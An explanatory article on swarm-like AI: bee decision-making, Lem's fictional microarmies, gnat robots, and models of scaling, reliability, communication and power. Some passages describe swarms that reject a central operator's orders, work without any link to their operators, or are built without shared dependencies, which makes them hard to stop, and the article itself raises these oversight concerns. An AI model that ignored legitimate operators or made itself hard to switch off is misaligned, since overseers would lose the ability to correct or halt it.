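# Swarm-like AI: intelligence spread across many small robots

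## What swarm-like AI means and who proposed it

Swarm-like AI is artificial intelligence that runs across many small robots acting together, like a colony of bees or ants, rather than in one large machine. The idea comes partly from biologists, who worked out how insect colonies reach decisions without a leader. It also comes from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who asked from the 1960s whether machines could work the same way, and from robot engineers who later took up the question. Lem and the engineers all expected such machines to be cheap and to keep working when some of them broke, but Lem also expected that nobody would be able to command them.

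In robotics, a swarm is a group of many robots that carry out a task through their combined behaviour, and each robot is a unit. Beni and Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems* (1993), which they first presented at a workshop in 1989. They had in mind large groups of simple simulated robots. Şahin writes in *Swarm robotics* (2005) that Beni meant the phrase as a "buzz word", and that people who studied social insects or wrote optimisation algorithms adopted it more readily than roboticists did. Beni later wrote in *From Swarm Intelligence to Swarm Robotics* that the vocabulary had become "somewhat confusing". It is still confusing, mainly because "swarm" covers three designs that differ in where the computing happens and where decisions are made.

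### Three designs under one name

In a modern warehouse, hundreds of wheeled robots fetch goods while one computer plans their routes. This is a centrally directed swarm, in which a computer or AI model elsewhere controls many small robots. Zhou and Hunt (2026) give warehouses as a landmark example in *Facultative Swarming*. They explain that a planner with complete information can allocate work almost optimally, and that engineers can verify what it will do. But they also note that the system is brittle when radio channels fill up or fail, and that a local jam can create more combinations of paths than the planner can search in time.

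Driverless cars that coordinate who goes first at a junction without traffic lights would be a swarm of capable units. Each car has enough computing power to recognise what is around it and plan its own path. The cars share their plans by radio, and no outside computer steers them. Because each car is fairly intelligent on its own, it can still function if the group loses its radio link.

The remaining design is the swarm of simple units, familiar from a school of fish turning away from a predator. Each fish follows local rules, which use only what it senses nearby or picks up from its neighbours. The standard robot example is the Kilobot, which is about as wide as an American quarter, moves by vibrating and signals to other Kilobots close by. A thousand of them have assembled themselves into shapes. No Kilobot has the computing power to plan for the group, and Zhou and Hunt note that central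 planning becomes intractable at that number anyway.

The group's behaviour in this last case is emergent, meaning that it follows a pattern nobody wrote into any unit's instructions. The word refers only to the level at which the pattern exists and does not imply anything mysterious. For example, no single fish has a rule describing the turn of the school. Likewise, an engineer cannot tell what a group of robots will do by inspecting one of them.

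Real systems can mix the designs. Zhou and Hunt propose robots that follow a central planner while conditions are good and switch to local rules when the link fails, when an enemy might detect the radio signals, or when the human operator drops out. They also describe work in which robots choose temporary "brain" robots from among themselves to supervise the others. Under their proposal, if the central computer appeared compromised, the robots would reject its orders and act by agreement among themselves. This protects against a hijacker, but it matters for oversight because the robots could also ignore a legitimate operator whose commands look odd.

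### From drones to molecules

"Small" can mean anything from centimetres to nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Nano-drones, which are flying robots of under about 50 grams, are centimetres across despite their name. Insect-sized robots are the next size down. In *Flight of the RoboBees*, Wood, Nagpal and Wei (2013) planned a flying robot a few centimetres long and weighing about half a gram, roughly a hundredth of the weight of the lightest autonomous aircraft of the time. Flynn, Brooks and Tavrow (2004) wanted robots "a millimeter or two in diameter". Their memo, *Twilight Zones and Cornerstones*, first circulated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1989. Microrobots are smaller than about a millimetre. The smallest are molecular machines, devices built to atomic or molecular precision and measured in nanometres. A cube one millimetre on a side has room for a trillion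 machines of 100 nanometres each.

Success with robots of one size is weak evidence that much smaller ones will work. As bodies shrink, surface forces such as friction outweigh gravity and inertia, which is why Wood and colleagues had to give up gears, bearings and electromagnetic motors even at the size of a bee. A successful drone swarm therefore doesn't prove that a cloud of microrobots could do the same work, but much of the literature on swarm-like AI moves from claims about one to claims about the other.

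### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

The honeybee swarm is the best-understood natural example of a group making a decision without a leader. In late spring or early summer, a strong colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm of up to 10,000 bees clusters on a branch and must find a new cavity to live in. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described the process in American Scientist in 2006, building on the German zoologist Martin Lindauer's observations from the 1950s.

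Only a few hundred bees, the scouts, take part. They search the surroundings and inspect a dozen or more holes while the rest sit still to save energy. A good hole has over 20 litres of space and a south-facing entrance that is under 30 square centimetres and several metres above the ground.

A scout that has found a usable hole returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, running forward while she shakes her abdomen and then circling back to repeat the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. She repeats the circuit more times for a better site. After her first visit to an excellent hole, she may dance 100 circuits or more, but she dances fewer for a mediocre one. Other scouts follow the dance, visit the site and may then dance for it themselves, so support grows faster for a better site. In a swarm that the researchers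 filmed in July 1997, scouts reported 11 sites during 16 hours of dancing over three days. No site dominated in the first half, but by the last few hours every dance was for the same one.

Growth alone could leave two good sites deadlocked. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, identified a signal that slows it. A scout follows a dancer for about three circuits, lunges at her, usually head first, and gives her a couple of short vibrating signals, each measured at about a fifth of a second. The signal discourages her from dancing. Scouts aim it mostly at dancers for sites other than their own. Through this "cross inhibition", each group of scouts suppresses its rivals, and the group that is ahead suppresses them most.

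In two experiments reported in the American Scientist article, a swarm's departure was predicted by a quorum, meaning a sufficient number of scouts at one site, rather than by agreement among the dancers. Both took place on Appledore Island off Maine, which has almost no trees and so no competing holes. Swarms given two identical, excellent boxes routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. They began to prepare for flight once 15 or more bees were at one box together, which implies about 150 visiting it in all. The researchers then put five good boxes side by side, which spread the visitors out and kept any single box from filling up. Swarms took off after 442 minutes on average, compared with 196 minutes with one box. Only four swarms were tested this way, but all four showed the delay. When the article appeared, researchers did not yet know how a scout senses the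 quorum.

Once they have a quorum, the scouts return to the cluster and press against the resting bees while making a high-pitched vibration called piping. The resting bees shiver until their flight muscles reach 33 to 35 degrees Celsius, which usually takes an hour or more, and then the swarm departs.

Engineers call this a best-of-n decision, in which a group chooses the best of n options without any member comparing them all. When offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, nearly all the test swarms chose the better, larger one, even though scouts never found it first. *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision*, a press release from the University of Bristol, home to several of the stop-signal study's co-authors, describes an "astonishing convergence" between bee swarms and brains, since both use cross inhibition.

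The likeness is real, but it is limited to choosing among options that individual bees have already scored. Each scout is itself a complex unit that can assess a dark cavity, fly home and encode the cavity's position in a dance. A robot builder who copies the voting still needs robots that can do the scout's work. The swarm also takes hours or days to answer a question that evolution fixed in advance. The mechanism doesn't produce plans of several steps or new questions.

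### Lem's case for artificial instinct

In Lem's 1964 novel *The Invincible*, a warship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a lost sister ship and finds clouds of tiny metal "flies", descended from machines that alien visitors left behind millions of years ago. The literary critic Hayles explains in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* why the flies took over the planet. The machines ran on sunlight, and smaller machines need less energy, so selection favoured small bodies over clever ones. The flies are nearly identical, so each is disposable. One fly can do very little, but a cloud of them generates electromagnetic fields strong enough to erase a person's memory. The humans cannot win and finally withdraw.

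Hayles argues that research on artificial life has since proved Lem right, because computer simulations reproduce flocks and schools with a few lines of code per animal, each animal responding only to its four or five nearest neighbours. These simulations show only coordinated movement, whereas the swarm in Lem's novel defeats a starship. Even in the novel, though, the cloud reacts to threats without planning.

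Lem (1983) turned the story into an argument nineteen years later in *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, an essay also known as "The Upside-Down Evolution". It is written as a review of a fictional military history from the year 2105. The evolution is "upside-down" because Lem's weapons shrink from large to microscopic, while life began with microscopic forms and evolved larger ones.

Lem's central claim is that most work needs no intelligence. According to his invented historians, 97.8 percent of jobs require only a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. His example is a digger wasp that paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, drags the cricket inside and lays an egg on it. He suggests that such a wasp may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck, had evolution wired it for that task. He concludes that engineers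 should have copied instinct instead of the brain, and that instinct must be easier to produce because it is almost a billion years older.

The percentage is a joke with a serious point behind it, but the wasp's skill is hard to extend to other work. It took evolution a very long time to produce and covers one task in one kind of setting, while a truck driver meets situations that nobody listed beforehand. If the remaining 2.2 percent of work includes designing the wasps, artificial instinct still depends on intelligence. Lem seems to have noticed this, because later in the essay non-living "microdesigners" take over the design of the soldiers.

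Lem's argument from survival starts with the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, which killed the large animals but hardly touched the insects. He concludes that the more destructive the weapon, the smaller a system must be to survive unharmed. A nuclear strike on a cloud of artificial locusts would tear holes in it, but they would fill up again. Large systems are also prone to internal failure. Lem writes that if a machine has a million parts and each fails one time in a million, a breakdown is certain. That is an overstatement, because if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. But the chance passes 99 percent after five rounds of operation, so his conclusion holds for any machine that needs every part to work.

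Lem's final argument is about cost. He writes that a First World War aeroplane cost about as much as a good car, a Second World War one as much as thirty cars, and a jet at the end of the century hundreds of millions of dollars. If that trend continued for eighty years, a superpower could afford only twenty to twenty-five new planes. Meanwhile, the price of computing would fall until a handful of processors cost no more than a handful of corn. In Lem's account, these two trends lead "microarmies" to replace armies of people and large machines.

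The microarmies Lem described need no officers, and some need no link to a command centre. Each is more complicated than an anthill, closer to an ecosystem, and even a university senate could not understand it well enough to inspect it. Nobody can interrogate a captured unit or be sure whether a hurricane or a cattle disease was an attack. Lem traced this loss of control to the same features that make the swarm effective, its numbers and the simplicity of its members.

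In Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy reviews the later novel in which Lem reused this material. Murphy praises the idea of evolution from large to small but objects that Lem dismisses the problems of power and communication. This is the most damaging gap in Lem's case, since the flies of Regis III run on sunlight just to suit the plot.

### Gnat robots and cheap rovers

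Anita Flynn, an engineer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reached a similar idea by asking why robots were so expensive. In *Gnat Robots (And How They Will Change Robotics)*, Flynn (1987) answered that they consisted mostly of motors, batteries and connectors. A big motor needs a big battery, which adds weight to the chassis, and the added weight requires a bigger motor. The sensors and processors already fitted on a few square inches of silicon, so she proposed to reverse this cycle by putting the whole robot, motor included, on one chip that a factory could make by the thousand.

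Two consequences interested her. The first was massive parallelism, in which millions of tiny robots could clean the barnacles off a ship at the same time, replacing one crane-like machine. The second was disposability, since a robot as cheap as a ballpoint pen doesn't have to be repaired or retrieved.

Flynn also checked whether a micromotor could supply enough power for flight. Her example was a rubber-band aeroplane about five inches long, which weighed 80 milligrams and needed 0.4 milliwatts to stay up. MIT was planning a micromotor less than a millimetre across, though she made clear that nobody had yet built it. By calculation, it would deliver 0.46 milliwatts to a load and could run on less than a milligram of solar cell. That was enough power, but the motor would turn 1,500 times too fast and produce about 1,270 times too little torque. A single gear to correct this would have been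 two metres in diameter. Her calculation showed that the idea broke no law of physics and that the mechanics would be the hard part.

Flynn then applied the idea to space with her colleague Rodney Brooks. In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989) argued that relying on one large planetary rover makes mission planners timid, since they cannot risk it on the rough ground where the interesting science is. With a herd of mass-produced rovers weighing one or two kilograms each, planners can accept that some will fail, because no single loss ends the mission.

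The small rovers could be simple because of how Brooks programmed robots. His "subsumption architecture" connects sensors to motors through layers of small programs, without a central map or any planning. A higher layer can override a lower one without altering it. Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram and was mostly built by two people in twelve weeks, used this architecture to walk over rough terrain. One rule lowered any raised leg, and another moved the other five legs back a little whenever one swung forward. Of its 57 small control programs, 48 were six copies of the same leg controller, and only five had any central role. Another robot, Squirt, took up little more than a cubic inch and ran on 1,300 bytes of code.

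"Out of control" in the title means out of the control of operators on Earth. Brooks and Flynn thought this would make robots more reliable, because a robot that reacts to its own sensors does better than one that waits minutes or hours for a radio signal, and leaving out the radio makes it simpler. They imagined a hundred rovers digging on the Moon for months before any astronaut arrived, without communicating with Earth. They described a swarm of gnat robots that, once switched on, would follow their programming without anyone directing them. This is harmless on the Moon, but in a city it would remove the usual means of calling the robots back.

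The most radical proposal in the paper was to scatter millions of tiny sensors over a planet. Each would uncover a small mirror when it detected, say, a certain chemical, and a satellite sweeping the surface with a laser would count the reflections. In the late 1990s Kristofer Pister and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a closely related plan called "smart dust". They aimed to build wireless sensor nodes of about a cubic millimetre, each holding a sensor, a processor, a power supply and a means of communication, and in some versions also a laser and a mirror. The nodes drift or lie where they fall. Because they only sense and report, they are much easier to build than a robot swarm.

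In *Fine Grained Robotics*, Flynn and Barrett (1991) stated the general hope behind all this work, that simple machines organised in the proper way can lead to "emergent solutions", as when termites build their mounds. They left largely to future research how to organise the machines.

### Robot colonies against single large models

Wood and colleagues, the team behind the RoboBee, a flying robot the size of a bee, made the most concrete case for a colony. They imagined a rescue worker releasing 1,000 robots, weighing less than a kilogram in all, at the site of a disaster. The mission would succeed even if only three robots found survivors and the other 997 failed, whereas a mission that relied on a single $100,000 robot would fail if that robot did. If each small robot had a 1 percent chance of success and the robots failed independently, the chance that at least three would succeed is about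 99.7 percent. But identical robots share their software, design and weather, and one fault common to all of them would reduce that chance to zero.

Their colony is also more centrally controlled than it sounds. Radio uses too much power for such small robots, so the team did not expect them to communicate with one another directly. The robots would fly back to the hive and deliver what they had found, and the hive would send more workers where there was more work. Karma, one of the two programming languages the team developed, works from a flowchart of tasks for the whole colony. Part of the design therefore belongs with the centrally directed swarms, and someone could switch off the hive.

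Amanda Prorok, a professor at the University of Cambridge, bases her argument on the resources AI needs rather than the cost of robot bodies. According to Gardner (2025), she says large AI models can need hundreds of gigabytes of working memory, so they run outside the robot and too slowly for rapid control. Making them more capable takes disproportionate amounts of energy, data and time. Prorok prefers collectives of diverse, specialised robots that learn from the start to work together and to recognise when they need help.

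These units are capable and quite unlike Lem's identical flies or Flynn's gnats. Her criticism of single large models is strongest for robots that must react in milliseconds, and weaker as a forecast about intelligence in general. Large models are expensive to improve, but many small ones may not reach the same level for less money, and a group of specialists also needs resources to coordinate, which a single model does not.

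### The claims at stake

Between them, these writers claim that many small robots would be cheaper and more robust than one large one. Whether they are cheaper depends on whether mass production saves more than the extra motors, batteries and radios cost. Whether they are more robust depends on how independent their failures are.

The third claim is that swarms are harder to stop. Lem states this outright, while the engineers mostly imply it when they praise machines that work without operators. How hard a swarm is to stop depends almost entirely on its design. Switching off one computer stops a centrally directed swarm, unless its units can carry on alone. A swarm of simple units has no central computer, though it may soon run out of power. Wood and colleagues put the likely flight time of their robot at a few tens of seconds.

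The boldest claim is that a swarm can be as intelligent as one large system. Bees are evidence for this in choosing among options, and fish in moving together. Lem did not quite believe it. He thought a swarm could win without being intelligent, and people worried about control should probably take that possibility more seriously than the idea of an intelligent swarm.

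## Mathematical models of when many small robots beat one large one

Whether many small robots outperform one large one depends largely on how much each robot loses by being small. Some modellers divide a fixed budget among more and more robots, while others add copies of the same robot. Most of the arithmetic can be checked by hand, but the answers depend on assumptions about speed, faults and communication, which must come from measurements.

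### Dividing one budget among n robots

Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026), in *Split over n resource sharing problem*, asked whether a designer with a limited resource, such as money, computing power or physical size, should build one capable robot or many simpler ones. They worked out the case of size. In their model, a total footprint A is split equally among n disc-shaped robots, which together must pass over every part of a square floor. Each robot drives straight for a while, then turns in a random direction.

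A disc with a footprint of A/n has a radius r = √(A/(πn)). When it moves at speed v(n), it sweeps a strip as wide as its diameter, so it covers new floor at a rate of 2r × v(n). At the start, before the robots begin to cross one another's tracks, the whole group covers new floor at a rate of

n × 2r × v(n) = 2√(An/π) × v(n)

Since A is fixed, the initial coverage rate is proportional to √n × v(n). The √n appears because dividing a disc into n equal smaller discs with the same total area multiplies the combined width by √n. For example, 100 discs ten centimetres across have the same total area as one disc a metre across, but span ten metres when placed side by side.

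The rest depends on how fast the small robots can move. For a group of 100, the formula gives these results:

| If a robot's speed | Each of the 100 moves at | The group covers new floor |
|---|---|---|
| does not depend on its size | full speed | 10 times as fast as one robot |
| falls in proportion to its radius | a tenth of full speed | as fast as one robot |
| falls in proportion to its footprint | a hundredth of full speed | a tenth as fast as one robot |

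If robots of every size travel the same number of body lengths per second, smaller robots are proportionally slower, and splitting the budget among more of them gains nothing. Soma and colleagues also modeled speed as dropping by a small fixed amount for every robot added. The best group size then lies between the extremes, at 417 robots for the values they chose.

Simulations with groups of up to 1,000 robots followed the formula. When the simulated robots jumped straight to random positions instead of driving there, every group size covered the floor equally fast. The advantage of splitting therefore comes from the wider strip that small robots sweep while they move.

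Small robots may also break down more often. To model this, the researchers gave every robot in a group of n a chance k(n) = β(1 − 1/n^α) of stopping for good at each time step. The chance is zero for a single robot and rises towards β, which they set at 0.1, as n grows, at a rate determined by α. All robots moved at the same speed, the condition most favourable to large groups. With α = 0.01, a group of 1,000 still beat the single robot, although small groups eventually fell behind it. With α = 0.1, the single robot overtook every group before it had covered much of the floor.

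The reason is how long the robots last. With α = 0.01, each of 1,000 robots has a 0.7 percent chance of failing per step and lasts about 150 steps on average, long enough for the group to sweep more than four times the area of the floor. With α = 0.1, the chance is 5 percent and the average robot lasts about 20 steps, so the group could sweep only about two-thirds of the floor even if no paths overlapped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups because the formula unrealistically assumes that a single robot never fails.

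Two other omissions favor the small robots. The large robot wanders as blindly as they do, although a real one could use its greater computing power to plan a route that avoids covering the same ground twice. The model also ignores parts that don't shrink with the robot. If each small robot needed a thousandth of the whole budget for a radio and a controller, 1,000 robots would have nothing left for motors.

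### Why adding robots first helps and then hurts

In the model of Soma and colleagues, the robots' total footprint stays the same as n grows, so the floor never gets more crowded. That footprint was only about 3 percent of the floor, and collisions made no significant difference. Buying more copies of the same robot does make the floor more crowded.

Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, compare robot swarms with parallel computers, for which Neil Gunther devised the "Universal Scalability Law". If one robot completes one unit of work per hour, N robots complete

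S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ, called contention, represents time lost queuing for something shared, such as a doorway or a radio channel. κ represents time lost to coordination, which grows with roughly the square of N because every robot may have to coordinate with every other. If κ is zero, output levels off at 1/σ however many robots join. If κ is positive, output peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls. For example, if σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.001, output peaks at 31 robots, which do the work of nine working without interference. A hundred robots do the work of 6.3, slightly less than ten robots would do under the same conditions.

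Gunther's law describes the curve but does not model what the robots are doing. Hamann and Reina derived a similar curve from a model in which each robot is working alone, interacting with others, or blocked. Robots that meet begin to interact, interacting robots sometimes block one another, and each blocked robot makes others more likely to get blocked. In a small group most robots work alone, but above a critical size blocked robots accumulate.

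They fitted these equations to published simulations of robots collecting scattered items. When the simulated robots could pass through one another, output levelled off because the items ran out. When the robots had solid bodies, output levelled off at a group size of about 20, on a scale adjusted to run from 1 to 100, and then dropped steeply. Throughput in a wireless network declined similarly beyond 13 on the same scale, as too many nodes competed for the channel. The equations fit the data well, but they have up to seven adjustable rates, so a good fit to a smooth curve is only modest evidence that the mechanism is right. They also treat any two robots as equally likely to meet, which is untrue of robots queuing at a doorway.

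Output per robot can rise at first as robots are added, if the task requires cooperation. Hamann and Reina cite a team of three robots that joined together to cross a gap too wide for any of them alone.

The bees' method of choosing a home can cause congestion too. Soma, Vardharajan and colleagues (2023), in *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms*, simulated up to 150 wheeled robots using a version of this method in a four-by-four-metre arena. Each robot sampled one of two zones, returned to a central nest and advertised what it had found, for longer if the zone was good. The best group size was roughly 20 to 60. With 150 robots and a radio range of 0.8 metres or less, no run reached a decision within 6,000 seconds. The advertising had sent so many robots to the better zone that they jammed at its edge and could not return to the nest to advertise it. Every run succeeded when the robots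 shared their results through a common memory, which each robot stored and updated by radio. Congestion was lowest when each robot also had a fixed job, either sampling one zone or relaying messages in the nest. Honeybees may avoid the problem because they fly and so few of them act as scouts.

Average performance can hide how close a swarm is to a jam. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated a warehouse in which thousands of robotic clothes hangers travel on rails, with 96 runs at each arrival rate. A few runs began to jam at about 10,000 arrivals an hour. Over a range of higher rates, some runs worked at full capacity and others stopped almost completely, with hardly any in between. The same split appeared when up to 20 robots pushed objects towards a goal. Groups of six did best on average, but with ten or more robots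 the runs divided into successes and failures. The researchers speculate that a real swarm tuned for peak output could be on "borrowed time", working well for a long period and then suddenly seizing up. If they are right, a short trial at full size would not reveal the problem.

### Redundancy and shared faults

Engineers have a standard formula for the claim that a swarm keeps working when members fail. Suppose that a task needs at least k of n robots, and that each survives the mission with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that enough of them survive is

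R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of n.

If at least 90 of 100 robots must survive and each survives with probability p = 0.95, the probability that the swarm succeeds, R, is 0.9885. The swarm fails in about 1.15 percent of missions, compared with 5 percent for one robot of the same quality. On average five robots fail, and the swarm can lose ten. But a small drop in p sharply reduces R. If p is 0.90, an average of ten robots fail and R falls to 0.58.

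A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a software error, that disables many units at once. If the model includes a 2 percent chance of such a fault disabling the whole swarm, R falls to 0.98 × 0.9885, or about 0.969. The swarm then fails in 3.1 percent of missions, and nearly two-thirds of those failures come from the shared fault. A single large robot with an overall reliability of 97 percent would do slightly better.

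Adding robots does not protect a swarm against a shared fault. If the swarm had 110 members and still needed 90, the chance of losing too many to independent faults would be less than one in a million, but a shared fault would still make the swarm fail 2 percent of the time. The 2 percent figure is only illustrative, but any shared-fault risk above about 1.2 percent would exceed the risk from all independent faults in the original swarm.

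Software, a radio channel or a charging station that the robots share can make many of them fail at once, but it also gives a legitimate operator a way to stop the swarm. A designer who removes these shared dependencies to make the swarm more robust will usually make it harder to switch off as well.

The formula also treats a robot as either working or gone, but a partly failed robot can do more harm than one that has failed completely. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* models a swarm that moves together towards a beacon. A robot whose motors have failed but which still signals its presence holds the others back, and the time they need to break free grows in proportion to the size of the swarm. For 40 robots it is almost an hour. If each robot breaks down every eight hours on average, between four and five of the 40 will fail in that time.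 The model allows only four failures, so the swarm's reliability is about 0.5. Larger swarms of this design are less reliable, although the calculation extrapolates from trials with ten robots.

How many faults a swarm can tolerate also depends on which part breaks. In a worked example from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), a group of 25 robots collecting and delivering items tolerated three members that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver. A useful robustness test must therefore cover several kinds of fault, including those that affect many robots at once. The tests in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) covered the permanent loss of up to two-thirds of the robots and, in simulation, 30-second failures of vision or communication across the whole swarm.

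### Which kinds of thinking can be divided

Robots can easily divide the work of sweeping a floor because none of them needs to know what the others have found. They can divide some judgements almost as easily. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each robot is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among 11 robots is right 75 percent of the time, and one among 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

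Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots*, simulated robots that voted on whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Accuracy followed the theorem when the robots could not get in one another's way. When they could, accuracy rose with group size and then declined. Independence matters here as much as it does for breakdowns, because robots with the same faulty sensor would all tend to vote for the same wrong answer.

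Other problems are hard to divide because each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in separately, so extra helpers speed up the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra helpers mostly wait, even though the two puzzles may need the same total amount of computing.

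Liu and colleagues use a definition from complexity theory, in which a problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows far more slowly than the problem's size, roughly as a power of its logarithm. Adding up a million numbers is parallel because enough processors could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. A problem is "inherently serial" if no such circuit exists. They classify accurate simulation of colliding bodies, many kinds of sequential decision, and mathematical question answering as inherently serial. This classification rests on a widely held but unproven belief that some problems solvable in reasonable time cannot be sped up in this way. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may still solve most cases that arise in practice, or give an answer that is close enough.

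Rule 110 is a row of cells that change between two states according to eight simple rules. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its immediate neighbours. In general, the only way to find out what the row will look like after many steps is to compute every step in turn. A swarm of simple units also follows local rules, so there may be no quicker way to predict its behaviour than to simulate the whole group.

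Communication delay limits any calculation whose parts must keep exchanging results. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, each depending on the last. A chip that takes a nanosecond per step finishes in a millisecond. If the steps alternate between two robots and each message takes a millisecond, the calculation takes about 17 minutes, and adding more robots would not shorten it.

Radio bandwidth sets another limit. If every robot must send a separate message to every other in each round, 100 robots send 9,900 messages and 1,000 robots send 999,000. On a channel that carries a million messages a second, the smaller group completes about 100 rounds a second and the larger group only one. Robots that communicate only with their neighbours use less bandwidth, but information spreads more slowly, since a message needs about 100 hops to cross a square formation of 10,000 robots.

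Large AI models also divide their work among many processors. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard design processes all of its input in parallel and gains serial steps by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. The processors in a data centre have much faster links than the robots in a swarm, which have little power and poor antennas for communicating.

Even with good links, splitting up reasoning can worsen results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the split over n question on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses software tools. They compared single agents with teams that had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which breaks into separate parts, a team under a coordinator scored 80.8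 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in a game, where each action depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues blame a "coordination tax". Team members lose information when they compress what they know into messages, whereas a single agent has its whole history available. Errors also spread and, by the researchers' measure, grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked in isolation and 4.4-fold in teams whose coordinator checked the work. Adding agents tended to lower scores when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of the tasks, so better models may weaken the case for teams on any given task.

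These results are rough, because the researchers' statistical model explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance, although it picked the best structure in 87 percent of new cases. Their agents also didn't have to deal with batteries, collisions or a crowded radio channel, all of which would make a robot swarm perform worse. The large gain on financial analysis came with a coordinator, so it supports centrally directed swarms more than leaderless ones like Lem's flies.

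### Collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the most ambitious version of the idea "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists today across many very general fields. He distinguishes it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

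The case for a swarm assumes that the work can be divided and that the members contribute more than it takes to organise them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could, at least as well. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could also try different approaches in turn. The argument is weaker for robots, because a faster mind does not let one body be in two places at once.

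How much a group gains from more members is also uncertain. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The exchange was informal and nobody had data to settle the question, but on either account, results did not grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

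Bostrom's definition also requires the members to be intellects already. A thousand capable robots might qualify in principle, but with a thousand Kilobots following local rules, one would still have to explain where the general intelligence comes from. The definition does not require the members to be small robots or to be far apart. A million copies of an AI model in one data centre would fit it just as well, and they could exchange results much faster.

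## Physical limits on power, computing, communication and movement

Each robot in a swarm must carry its energy or collect it along the way, whereas a data centre takes its electricity from the grid. A robot's power budget is the total power it has for moving, sensing, computing and communicating. A nano-drone's budget is about 7.6 watts, nearly all of which is used to stay in the air. A microrobot's can be as low as 100 nanowatts. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a swimming robot designed to that budget, a third of a millimetre long and from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan. The drone has about 76 million times as much power, so a plan that suits one may not work for the other.

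### What changes as a robot shrinks

If a robot is made smaller with the same shape and materials, its weight and the energy in its battery fall with the cube of its length, because both depend on volume. The light it can catch depends on area, so it falls only with the square of its length.

| Quantity | Varies as | For a robot ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, stored energy | L³ | 1/1,000 |
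| Light collected | L² | 1/100 |
| Pull of surface tension | L | 1/10 |
| Ideal power for hovering | L^3.5 | about 1/3,200 |
| Output of an electromagnetic motor | L⁴ | 1/10,000 |

As a robot shrinks, the energy it can store falls faster than the light it can collect, so very small robots do better with solar cells than with batteries. Good storage materials hold about one megajoule per litre, according to *Hydrodynamics of robotic micro-swimmers in confinement* (2026). The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres. If its whole body were a battery, it would hold 3.6 millijoules, enough for ten hours at 100 nanowatts, but it would have no room for a processor or any other part.

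Surface forces decrease most slowly as robots get smaller. A robot a tenth as long weighs a thousandth as much, but surface tension still pulls on it a tenth as hard, which is a hundred times stronger relative to its weight. This effect lets insects stand on ponds, but it also makes wet microrobots stick to their dish. However, small bodies survive most crashes because they hit the ground so lightly.

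### Why small flyers use so much power

A hovering machine stays up by pushing air downwards. Pushing a lot of air slowly takes less power than pushing a little air fast, so large propellers are efficient. The standard formula appears in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021):

P = (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA))

Here m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of air and A the total area the propellers sweep. The figure of merit, η, is the propellers' efficiency, typically 0.5 to 0.7.

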